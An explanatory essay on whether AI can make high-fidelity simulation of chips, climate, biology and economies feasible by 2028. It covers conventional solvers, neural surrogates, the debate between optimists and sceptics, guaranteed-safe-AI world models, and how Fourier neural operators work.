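# Can AI make high-fidelity simulation of complex systems feasible by 2028?

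## What a high-fidelity simulation is, and what would count as success by 2028

A simulator is a program that computes how a system will behave from its starting state and the rules or patterns that govern it. Engineers use simulators to estimate how much lift a wing will produce or how hot a chip will run before building it, and weather services run them every day. A simulation is high-fidelity if it matches the real system closely enough for a stated use, in the quantities and across the range of conditions that matter for that use. The same program can be accurate enough for choosing between two wing shapes but not nearly accurate enough for certifying one. The forecast is that by the end of 2028, AI will make such simulations feasible for chips, factories, the climate, living systems and economies, in enough detail to replace much real-world testing.

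A lot hangs on it, because experiments set the pace of most physical technology. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes systems that form hypotheses, run simulations and direct laboratory robots, and notes that they can repeat simulations without tiring. The robots still have to wait for cells to grow or a part to fail. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would then make it only twice as fast. If simulators could stand in for most of the experiments, that ceiling would go, and AI-run research could speed up physical technology far more. (Optimists and sceptics disagree about how many experiments could really go.)

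### How a conventional simulator works

Heat spreading along a metal rod is about the simplest case that has all the parts. Take a copper rod at 20 °C and press one end against something at 100 °C. The *state* is the temperature at every point of the rod at one moment. The rule is a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation relating how a quantity changes in space to how it changes in time:

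$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \alpha \, \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}$$

The equation means that a spot warms when its neighbours are on average hotter, and the bigger the gap, the faster it warms. The constant α, the diffusivity, measures how readily the metal passes heat along, and for copper it is roughly 1 cm² per second. The equation does not supply that number, so someone has to heat a real rod and pick the value that best reproduces the thermometer readings. Modellers call this calibration.

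A computer cannot store a temperature for infinitely many points, so the program keeps one for each point on a *grid*, here 1 cm apart. It also moves through time in jumps, the *time step*. The equation then turns into arithmetic:

$$T_i^{\text{new}} = T_i + r\,(T_{i-1} - 2T_i + T_{i+1}), \qquad r = \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{\Delta x^2}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the grid spacing and $\Delta t$ the time step. The program also needs *boundary conditions*, meaning what happens at the two ends: here the hot end stays at 100 °C and the far end lets no heat out. With a time step of a quarter of a second, r is ¼. After one step the point next to the hot end is at 20 + ¼(100 − 40 + 20) = 40 °C. After two steps it is at 50 °C and the next point along has reached 25 °C. A few thousand repetitions give the temperature of the whole rod some minutes later.

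A conventional solver is a program that solves the governing equations step by step on a grid or mesh, with no learned parts. Weather models and crash simulators work the same way, but they track many more quantities at each point than a solver for the heat equation does, and their equations are much harder to solve. Programs can also step the state of a cell or an economy forward, but there are no agreed governing equations for either.

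### Why detail is expensive

One-second steps are too long for the rod. They make r equal to 1, and after three steps the computed temperature is 180 °C at the first point and −60 °C at its neighbour, although the rod was never hotter than 100 °C or colder than 20 °C. The errors keep growing with further steps. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) gives the limit for this scheme, which amounts to $2\alpha\,\Delta t/\Delta x^2 \le 1$. A finer grid therefore needs shorter steps. Halving the spacing cuts the longest safe step to a quarter, so the simulation needs twice as many points and four times as many steps, or eight times the work.

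In simulations of flows, waves and impacts, the longest safe time step usually shrinks in proportion to the spacing, not to its square, because a disturbance must not cross more than about one cell per step. But most of these simulations are three-dimensional, so halving the spacing gives 2 × 2 × 2 times as many cells and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work. The manual for the engineering program Abaqus gives this calculation in *Cost of mesh refinement in implicit and explicit analyses*. A grid ten times finer takes 10,000 times as much work.

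Implicit methods, which solve for all the new values at once, can get around the step limit because they often stay stable with much longer steps. But each step requires solving a large system of simultaneous equations, and the Abaqus manual gives roughly 64 times as much computation per halving of the spacing for many such problems. For the atmosphere, computation grows less than the rule implies, because modellers refine the horizontal grid more than the vertical one. *Mmm-k scale climate models* (Gavin, 2022), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, gives about a factor of ten per halving.

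Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, refined a model of the atmosphere, land and ocean from 10 km grid spacing to 1.25 km, which is three halvings. The atmosphere kept its 90 layers, so its number of cells rose 64-fold, and the time step fell from 75 seconds to 10. Together, these changes multiplied the computation for the atmosphere by 480. On 20,480 superchips, about 85% of the German supercomputer JUPITER, the model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. At that speed, a single run of one simulated century would take about eight months, and climate scientists want many runs.

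AI is supposed to overcome this limit on computing. The limit is real, but it is only part of why a simulation differs from the system it simulates.

### Where the errors come from

A simulator can be wrong in four ways, and the rod can show all of them.

- The equations can be wrong. A real rod loses heat to the air, and the equation above has no term for that.
- The grid can be too coarse, so that the arithmetic departs from the equation it is meant to solve.
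- The inputs can be wrong: the hot end is really at 97 °C, or the rod did not start at an even 20.
- The constants can be wrong, because the metal is an alloy and somebody looked up pure copper.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division under more formal names. The errors can also hide one another. If an engineer calibrates the diffusivity on a rod that is losing heat to the air, the fitted value will partly make up for the missing heat-loss term. The program will then match that rod well but give wrong results for a longer rod or one in a draught.

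More computing power directly addresses the coarse grid by allowing a finer one. It helps somewhat with inputs and constants, since modellers can run the simulation with thousands of different values and compare the results with whatever measurements they have. It does very little to fix wrong equations. Gavin points out that even at 1 to 2 km grid spacing, climate models would still need parameterizations (formulas that stand in for processes too small for the grid) to represent the fine-scale physics inside clouds, and that this physics accounts for most of the disagreement between models over how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

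Some systems add a difficulty that no improvement in the program removes. In a chaotic system small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, roughly as

$$\text{error}(t) \approx \text{error}(0)\; e^{\lambda t}$$

with λ positive. The practical meaning is that better measurements give poor returns. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. Weather is the standard example, and for half a century the usual estimate of its limit has been about two weeks. That figure may be too pessimistic. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) researchers used a machine-learning weather model to adjust the starting state and got useful skill out to at least 33 days. These were hindcasts, though, forecasts of weather that had already happened, so the researchers had the outcome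 to adjust against. Someone forecasting next month does not.

Chaos limits how well a simulation can predict a particular course of events, but in principle it doesn't prevent the simulation from predicting averages and frequencies. Nobody can compute whether it will rain in Hamburg on a given day in 2050, but a climate model could still get the number of wet days per decade right. So a simulation of a chaotic system often has to be judged on whether it matches the real system's statistics, which is a weaker requirement but sometimes enough for the intended use.

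### Checking a simulator

Engineers check a simulator in two ways. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its predictions match measurements of the real system. The NPARC Alliance describes verification as solving the equations right, and its *Validation Assessment*, a guide to fluid simulation that NASA publishes, describes validation as solving the right equations.

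The rod program is easy to verify because the heat equation has exact solutions for simple cases, and theory predicts how fast the program's results should approach them. If the spacing is halved and the time step shortened to match, the error should fall to about a quarter. If it doesn't, the program probably has a bug. Most learned models can't be checked this way. Jakeman and colleagues point out that for most neural networks there is no known rate at which error should shrink as the network or its training data grow, and that in practice the error often stops improving. They recommend running the convergence tests anyway and reporting the results, which is sensible but much weaker than checking against a theoretical rate.

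According to the NPARC guide, modellers can validate a code only for a range of applications that has experimental data, and anything beyond that range counts as "prediction". The data also become scarcer as the test gets closer to the real system. For air flowing over a flat plate, experimenters can measure nearly everything. For a complete engine inlet in a wind tunnel, they get less detail and may not know the incoming flow very well. Jakeman and colleagues describe the same pattern for a Greenland glacier. Modellers calibrate on measured surface speeds, validate on the past decade's retreat, and then forecast the ice lost by 2100, for which there are no measurements. This restriction matters a great deal for the 2028 forecast because people mostly build simulators for the cases they can't or won't measure.

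(A warning about words. In machine learning, "validation" often means scoring a model on held-back examples from the same pool as its training data. A model can do very well on that and never have met a measurement, if the pool came from another simulator.)

The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the question. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation* distinguishes, in rising order of difficulty, a general picture of the flow, the change in some quantity between two designs, and the absolute value of that quantity. Differences are easier to predict than absolute values because errors partly cancel. If a simulator overstates the drag of both the old wing and the new one by about the same amount, the difference still comes out about right. A lot of useful engineering simulation relies on this cancellation, which is one reason a mediocre simulator can replace many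 tests but not the final one.

### Where AI comes in

AI can enter a simulator in three ways, and they do different things to the errors above.

A surrogate, or emulator, is a model trained to reproduce the output of a compute-intensive simulator using less compute. For the rod, one would run the solver a thousand times with different end temperatures and diffusivities, then train a neural network to predict the final temperatures directly from those settings. Neural operators are a more general version that map whole functions to other functions. A surrogate saves compute by skipping the solver's small steps and jumping directly to a later state on a coarser grid. For long simulations, it often runs as a rollout, feeding its output back in as input, so its errors can accumulate.

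A surrogate inherits the assumptions of the solver that generated its training data. Jakeman and colleagues discuss a network that predicts glacier speed from ice thickness and friction. Its training data came from a solver that used a simplified version of the equations of ice flow, so the network could not learn what the simplification left out from any amount of such data. Köhler analyses how a surrogate can sometimes be more accurate than the solver it was trained on, but this applies only to the error from the grid and time step, not to errors in the equations.

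A hybrid model keeps a conventional solver and uses a learned component for the parts that are too fine or too poorly known to compute. For the rod, it could keep the heat equation and learn the heat loss to the air from measurements. This can correct wrong equations, but only if someone has measured the effect of what they leave out.

The remaining option is to learn the whole model from measurements, without using a solver at any stage. For a rod, this means training on thousands of thermometer records from real rods instead of using the heat equation. Such a model can't pick up errors from a wrong equation, but nothing built into it makes it conserve energy. It also needs far more data. Weather has decades of records, but the data requirement is a serious problem for most of biology.

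All three add errors that conventional solvers do not have. Some come from finite, noisy training data, and others come from the training itself. Jakeman and colleagues note that the same network trained twice from different random starting points can end up with different parameters, so they ask developers to report how much the results vary.

A digital twin is a simulator of one particular object or plant, kept up to date with measurements from it. The simulator can be conventional, learned or mixed. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, stress that information must flow both ways, with the twin's predictions informing decisions about the real object. Incoming measurements correct the simulator's inputs and constants as the object ages, and show operators when the model has started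 to drift.

### Three claims and four tests

"AI will make high-fidelity simulation feasible" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for the easiest one as evidence for the others.

1. *A fast copy*: AI reproduces an existing simulator much more cheaply, within a known range of conditions.
2. *A better predictor*: a simulator with AI in it predicts new real cases more accurately than today's simulators do.
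3. *A replacement for experiments*: the simulator is good enough that people can skip most of the physical tests they now run.

Checking that a surrogate is a fast copy of a program doesn't require a laboratory. If the rod surrogate agrees with the rod program to within a tenth of a degree and runs a thousand times faster, it is a fast copy. But if the real rod is five degrees cooler than the program predicts because of the air, the surrogate will also be wrong by about five degrees. Showing that a simulator predicts better than earlier ones requires new measurements. Replacing experiments requires more than that, because an engineer may still be unwilling to skip the test even if the simulator is better than all its predecessors. Replacement can also be partial. Cutting the number of prototypes from a hundred to ten would count as replacing most experiments.

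The deadline is 31 December 2028, the latest date that "by 2028" can reasonably mean. Simulation can be feasible without being adopted, so a simulator that demonstrably could replace most tests of some kind would count, even if regulators still required the tests.

Simulating a chip is very different from simulating a cell or an economy, but the same four tests apply to all of them. The most important is accuracy on new real cases, checked against measurements that were not used to build or tune the simulator. Agreement with another simulator supports only the claim that the new one is a fast copy of it.

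A high-fidelity simulator also has to work across a wide range of conditions. Most interesting experiments, such as testing a new drug or alloy, are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the cases the model was trained on. A simulator that works only near its training data can therefore replace little more than routine tests.

A surrogate's total computing time has to include everything, including the solver runs that produced its training data. If training took a thousand runs, the surrogate saves no time until people have used it more than a thousand times. A design search with a million candidates easily passes that threshold, but the threshold may rule out a surrogate for a one-off climate projection. The surrogate also has to be compared with a good conventional solver at the same accuracy.

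Known error is the test that gets the least attention. An engineer who knows that a predicted temperature is accurate to within three degrees can add a margin and skip the measurement. If the prediction is usually within one degree but occasionally off by thirty without warning, the engineer still has to measure every time, even though the typical error is smaller.

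## What optimists, sceptics and those in between argue

Two essays in the same 2026 issue of *Daedalus* start from the premise that AI can propose new molecules, materials and devices much faster than anyone can test them, so testing limits scientific progress. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, concludes that AI should learn physics well enough to make many of the tests unnecessary. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, concludes that chemists need laboratories that can test faster.

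Much of the argument about the forecast is about that disagreement, but neither essay gives a date, and nor do most of the other works in the debate. They are good evidence about the obstacles to simulation, but fairly indirect evidence about whether it will be feasible by 2028.

### Simulating instead of testing

Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, led the team that invented neural operators, so she is partly arguing for her own technique. She compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack, and says an AI that only generates hypotheses makes the haystack bigger. She doubts that a model trained on text can pick out the ideas that will work, and wants models that learn from physical data at every scale from molecules to the planet.

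She also concedes a lot to the sceptics. Models that learn only from data extrapolate badly, she writes, and tend to be overconfident when they do. Her remedy is to build known physics into the training. For the copper rod, a network with adjustable parameters θ would predict a temperature $T_\theta$ at every point and moment, and training would minimise something like

$$\text{mean}\,(T_\theta - T_{\text{solver}})^2 \;+\; w\cdot\text{mean}\left(\frac{\partial T_\theta}{\partial t} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 T_\theta}{\partial x^2}\right)^2$$

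The first term penalises disagreement with the solver's runs. The second penalises temperatures that break the heat equation, even where nobody has run the solver. The weight w sets how much the equation counts. Neural operators accept data on any grid, so developers can train on many coarse runs that take little compute and a few fine ones that take much more, then impose the equation on a grid finer than either. Anandkumar argues that this can make a network more accurate than its training data. But if the equation is wrong, as it is for a rod that loses heat to the air, the second term pushes the network's predictions away from the true temperatures. She relies on adding real measurements to address that kind of error.

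She would also rather replace conventional solvers than add learned corrections to them, as hybrid models do. Hybrids apply these corrections on the solver's coarse grid, where many different fine-scale flows look identical but need different corrections, so the network has no single right answer to learn. Her group proved that networks that replace the whole solver need less data than hybrids to estimate the long-run statistics of chaotic systems. Hybrids also still have to run the slow solver, and she says that dropping it makes simulation 10,000 to a million times faster.

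Her best example is a catheter. Bacteria can swim up a catheter against the flow and infect the patient. Her colleagues used a neural operator to predict the density of bacteria in the fluid for a given inner shape of the tube. Neural operators are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a slight change in the shape would change the prediction. The designers could therefore adjust the shape little by little to keep the bacteria out. The final design cut contamination about a hundredfold. It needed one set of physical experiments, whereas designers would normally build and test one version after another.

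Simulation did replace most of the experiments in this project, but the conditions were favourable. The designers cared about only one quantity, in a small tube, and were able to check the answer in a laboratory at the end. A single success also doesn't show how often the same method produces a design that fails its one laboratory test.

Investors are backing something similar at a much larger scale. Project Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos co-founded and runs with the physicist Vik Bajaj, raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*). It aims to build an "artificial general engineer". Bezos said in November that the company's system can design an analogue chip, a radio device or a valve in 12 hours, and that the same job takes 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿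 (2026, *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*) reports that Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, is trying the tools on two projects.

If Bezos is right, design has become several hundred times faster in elapsed time. But Prometheus has published almost no details, so nobody outside the company can check how the designs perform once built, or how much testing they still need. A sceptic could also cite Bezos's remark that a room of great physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, would have no idea how to make a toaster oven, because theoretical physics and engineering work at different levels of detail.

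### Getting round slow experiments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A common objection is that even a superhuman AI would have to wait for its experiments. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular simulation technique.

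They accept that this wait limits how much a project gains from faster thinking, but they argue that a clever enough scientist can often get by with fewer or quicker experiments. Sometimes the data already in hand contain the answer, a faster test is just as reliable, or several quick, unreliable tests are enough when combined. A clever enough designer can also skip the test by building a device that works whichever theory is true.

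Their favourite case is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, four years after he completed it (eight, according to the page), but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. A careful enough reasoner could have accepted it on that basis. Their example of people working directly on a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

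Most of this is an argument for better experiments, and only the point about existing data is really about simulation. So technology could speed up a great deal in the way they describe without the 2028 forecast coming true. Some of the workarounds also have limits that intelligence doesn't remove. If each quick test has a random error of typical size σ and all of them share a bias b, then the average of n tests has an expected squared error of

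$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More tests reduce the second term but not the first. Testing ten thousand dishes of mouse cells gives a very precise answer, but only about mouse cells. Relativity was also an unusually favourable case, since it has very few adjustable constants and a handful of precise observations could settle it. A living cell has thousands of reaction rates, and if nobody has measured the ones that matter, many different models may fit the existing data equally well.

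The If Anyone Builds It page gives no date either. Its argument is about minds that think at least as well as people and thousands of times faster, so its relevance to 2028 depends on whether such AI exists by then.

### Why sceptics keep the laboratory

Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, has spent a decade trying to connect AI to real chemistry. He says a molecule that looks excellent on a computer can take months or years to make, and that AI's top-scoring designs often underperform once made. Experiments therefore remain, in his words, "the final arbiter". He uses the term "execution gap" for the distance between a design and a tested substance.

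Even a perfect simulator would leave part of that gap. If a program correctly predicted that a molecule would cure a disease, chemists would still have to work out how to make it. They would need more predictions, about reactions, impurities and yields, and then somebody would have to handle sticky powders and viscous liquids. As a graduate student, Coley worked on a platform that made drug molecules using AI-planned reactions and a robot. It worked "within narrow boundaries". He compares the AI's recipes to the instructions children write, as an exercise, for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, where every missing detail causes trouble.

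Measuring the result can be hard too. Coley gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new inorganic materials. Other chemists disputed what it had made.

Sceptics usually cite a claim Google DeepMind made the same year, that its AI had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, an enormous expansion of known materials. *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (McGreivy, 2025) recounts that materials scientists who went through the structures found mostly junk and said the paper reported no new materials. Anandkumar also cites the episode as a warning. Chemists want materials that someone can make and that do a useful job, and calculating that a crystal would hold together doesn't show that it meets either requirement.

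McGreivy himself criticises the evidence for AI simulators in general. A physicist, he turned to AI during his doctorate at Princeton because he expected it to speed up plasma research and, he says, because of the salaries. In 2019 he tried physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained to satisfy an equation directly, without solver data, much like the second term in the formula above. The paper that introduced them showed success on a series of classic equations. When McGreivy replaced one of its examples with another very simple equation, the network's answer looked nothing like the exact solution. It looked right after a lot of tuning, but on slightly harder equations no amount of tuning helped.

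A friend at another university had run into the same trouble, but neither of them published it. Four years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail. McGreivy thinks researchers commonly publish their successes and not their failures, so the literature makes the methods look better than they are. Researchers also have reason to keep using AI, since scientists who do get about three times as many citations on average. He and his adviser later reviewed claims that AI beats conventional solvers on fluid problems and found that most rested on weak comparisons. He advises reading impressive AI-for-science results with the same suspicion as surprising results about nutrition.

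This is a strong reason to discount published speed-ups, but weaker evidence about what the technology will be able to do, since a field can exaggerate its results and still improve. McGreivy accepts that AI has brought real progress in protein folding and weather forecasting. He expects AI to be a normal tool of gradual progress unless there are major breakthroughs in advanced AI, which he considered unlikely. He was writing about specialised networks, not general-purpose AI that can do research. General-purpose AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his exception for major breakthroughs matters more now.

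### Simulating to choose, testing to confirm

People between these positions expect AI simulators to narrow down the candidates, and conventional solvers and laboratories to check those that remain. An AI simulator might score a million designs, a solver recheck the best thousand, and a laboratory test the final ten.

A simulator can be wrong quite often and still eliminate nearly all the laboratory tests. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 candidate molecules work. A simulator picks out 8 of those 10 and wrongly passes 1% of the rest, which is about 100 molecules. The laboratory would then find 8 good molecules in 108 tests, instead of the roughly 8,000 it would need if it tested at random. But more than nine in ten of the molecules the simulator recommended would fail. Coley's observation that AI's top candidates often disappoint is therefore compatible with Anandkumar's claim that AI can remove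 most of the testing.

The weak point is the two good molecules that the simulator rejected. Nobody tests rejected candidates, so these mistakes go unnoticed, and models are most likely to get unusual molecules wrong. This may not matter to a chemist who only wants one good drug, but it matters a great deal to someone checking a reactor design for every way it could fail, because a missed failure could be disastrous.

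Two researchers who responded to McGreivy's review hold versions of this moderate view. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, had independently reached similar conclusions and moved to weather and climate, where he thought AI had more to offer. Johannes Brandstetter, co-founder of a company that sells AI physics simulations, argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems than on the simple ones in academic papers. His argument is plausible because conventional solvers work best on simple problems, but he has a commercial interest in making it.

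The catheter also fits the moderate view, although Anandkumar has larger ambitions. Moderates predict that one round of confirmation will replace many rounds of trial and error. If they are right, the forecast could come true for some products without anyone trusting a simulator with the final decision, because partial replacement counts.

Coley hopes that robotic laboratories will become good enough that requesting an experiment might feel much like requesting a long-running simulation. Chemists would then have less need for the simulation.

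### A safety plan that needs a model of the world

Some AI safety researchers need a simulator to do far more than produce a shortlist. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful AI should supply a mathematical guarantee that it won't cause certain harms. They argue that testing is not enough, because testers can always miss a dangerous case.

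The guarantee has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how anything the AI does would affect the world. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the AI's outputs stay within the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't. For an AI that designs drugs, the specification might limit how harmful a molecule can be, and the world model would have to predict what each molecule does in the body.

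The proof is only ever about the model, so its value depends on how well the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is 99.9% if each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error, but 37% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The higher error rate is acceptable for screening molecules but not for a safety guarantee.

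Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would offer. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics rank higher still. They admit that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells are like, which people have to measure.

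Some optimists answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty and yield a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would prove that good enough world models are possible. That inference seems hasty. A guarantee has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker can choose one through the predictable parts of the world and needs to be right only about the things the plan relies on.

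In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, objects that the scheme replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model is accurate, when some of reality is unknown. His example is a proposal to require proof that whatever DNA synthesis machines print is safe for humans, but biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA already in the human body does.

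### Are the known laws of physics enough?

In August 2024, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) started a long exchange about this question on the forum LessWrong. Andrew Dickson argued that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete rules. In one of his examples, engineers on the Perseverance Mars lander used a verification tool to prove that certain faults could not occur in its software, but their proofs did not address whether it would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

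Dickson added that even with complete rules, a simulation needs data on its starting state. Google researchers had mapped a fragment of brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that level of detail, a full brain would take over a million petabytes. He also did not expect human-level AI to change much soon, since experts had already spent millions of hours on these models and were still far from what the proofs would need. He thought help on that scale would come only with superhuman AI, "if it comes at all".

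Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, disagreed about the rules. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, he argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. They hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. Engineers do not calculate from particles, he added, because each discipline has layers of simpler models, each built on the one below. Chip designers, for example, work with ones and zeros, which depend on the chip's physical layout, which in turn depends on the physics of its materials.

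He also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its total energy never changes:

$$E = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2$$

The term with the speed v can't be negative, so the weight can never be further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from the middle. Finding this limit doesn't require calculating the motion step by step, so no errors build up. Such limits can be enough for a safety proof, but they usually aren't enough for choosing the best of a thousand valve designs, so this reply supports guaranteed safe AI more than it supports the forecast.

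One commenter under the post argued to the physicists that an educated person who knew the fundamental laws but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure, including exotic forms such as ice VII. The commenter's reason was that, in practice, scientists fill the gaps between the layers with measurements. Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulation, replied that a large enough computer would calculate the right freezing point from the laws alone, with no adjustable numbers.

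Optimists, sceptics and those in between can all find support in research on water. Scientists have calculated water's freezing point "from scratch" with the help of machine learning (Chemistry World, *Scientists finally calculate water’s freezing point from scratch*). Princeton Engineering describes AI-aided simulations, based on quantum mechanics, that follow hundreds of thousands of atoms through the first steps of freezing, though only for a fraction of a second. In *Plastic Ice VII*, Rescigno, Toffano and colleagues (2025) found the first experimental evidence for a form of ice that theorists had long predicted, in which the molecules keep their places in the crystal but rotate.

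On the other side, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers squeezed water in a diamond press. Ice VI is the most stable form at that pressure, and according to the usual theory, water should end up in that form. Instead, it turned into a new form, ice XXI, and then into ice VII. This didn't contradict the fundamental laws, but knowing the most stable form wasn't enough to predict which one would appear.

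Omohundro is probably right that the equations for water are known, but Dickson is right that knowing them doesn't make reliable predictions easy to compute. Water is also about the easiest case in chemistry, with three atoms to a molecule and centuries of measurements to check against. Cells and economies are far harder. However, a reader of Dickson's post fairly pointed out that some safety proposals require much less than he assumed. For example, a DNA synthesizer that provably won't print certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body.

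Omohundro also comes closer than anyone else here to naming a date. In the same discussions, he called Leopold Aschenbrenner's timelines technologically plausible. Aschenbrenner had argued that AI could match human experts by about 2027, but Omohundro did not derive a date for simulation from this.

### How Safeguarded AI changed its aims

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched it and is now its technical adviser. The original plan included using AI, with quantitative safety guarantees, in real "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

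ARIA has since cancelled the second funding call for those applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* page describes a new plan, dated May 2026, that focuses on tools that let fleets of AI agents write formally verified software and models, and on demonstrating the tools' value in cybersecurity. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will try to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

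ARIA attributes the change to the urgency of cyberdefence rather than to Dickson's objections. AI advanced faster than the programme had projected, and ARIA had wrongly hoped that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. ARIA still lists electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials among the areas where it might demonstrate the tools, and existing physical projects will run to their planned end. But the change moves the programme towards software, where Dickson's objections are weakest. Code specifies exactly what software will do, apart from hardware faults, so there is much less of the world to model.

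### The questions that divide them

Five questions would change people's minds if someone settled them.

- How much cheaper is a learned simulator than the best conventional solver at the same accuracy, once the cost of training is included? Anandkumar's speed-ups of up to a million times and McGreivy's suspicion of such figures can't both be a good guide.
- How far from its training data can a simulator go before its predictions fail, does adding known physics extend that range, and does the simulator give any warning when it has gone too far?
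- Where nobody knows the governing equations, as in most of biology and all of economics, can AI learn good enough substitutes from data?
- Do the necessary measurements exist, and if they don't, can anyone collect them by 2028?
- How much faster will the work go when AI agents write the solvers, train the surrogates and run the laboratories?

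## Whether AI solvers are cheaper than conventional ones at the same accuracy

A trained network can return the state of a simulated flow within milliseconds, but people disagree about what to compare it with. Published speed-ups usually compare one run of the network with one run of the solver that supplied its training data. This leaves out the computation used for training, and it often compares a rough answer with a precise one. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes speed-ups of 45,000 times for weather forecasting (the best-known success of learned simulators), 26,000 times for car aerodynamics and 700,000 times for storing carbon dioxide underground. None of these figures includes the computation used to generate the data or train the network.

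### How a Fourier neural operator works

Most of the tests below use some version of the Fourier neural operator, the best-known design from Anandkumar's group. It uses the fact that some equations become very simple when the state is written as a sum of waves.

Bend the copper rod into a ring 20 cm round, so that it has no ends. Any pattern of temperature around the ring is a sum of waves: one that rises and falls once on the way round, one that does so twice, and so on. Under the heat equation each wave keeps its shape and shrinks. After a time t its height has fallen by the factor

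$$e^{-\alpha k^2 t}, \qquad k = \frac{2\pi}{\text{wavelength}}$$

After ten seconds, the 20 cm wave is down to 37% of its original height, and a 2 cm wave has almost vanished. So predicting the temperature only takes splitting the starting pattern into waves, multiplying each by one number and adding them up again. A network could learn those numbers from examples and ignore the short waves with almost no loss of accuracy.

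Fluids are harder because their waves interact, and large eddies can break up into small ones. A Fourier neural operator therefore repeats the routine several times, with a step in each round that lets the waves affect one another. The sizes below come from the version that Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, tested on two-dimensional problems. (This is a different Huang. Stuart is one of the inventors of the Fourier neural operator.)

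1. *Lift the input.* At every grid point the network turns the few numbers that describe the state into a list of 64, which gives it 64 fields to work with.
2. *Transform to frequencies.* A fast Fourier transform rewrites each field as a sum of waves.
3. *Keep the low ones.* The network keeps waves with up to 16 cycles across the domain in each direction, 1,089 in all, and drops the rest.
4. *Multiply by learned weights.* Each remaining wave has its own 64 × 64 table of weights, which rescales and shifts the wave and mixes the 64 fields.
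5. *Transform back* to values on the grid.
6. *Add a local term*, which the network calculates at each point from the values and slopes there. This carries the fine detail that the third step threw away.
7. *Apply a nonlinearity*, a fixed curve that bends every value. Without it, any number of rounds would amount to one big multiplication, and the waves could never interact.
8. *Repeat* steps 2 to 7, four to six times in most of these tests.
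9. *Project to the output*, turning the 64 numbers at each point into the quantity someone wants, such as pressure.

Leaving out the slopes, one round is

$$g_{\text{new}} = g + \sigma\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R \cdot \mathcal{F}g\big) + Wg + b\right)$$

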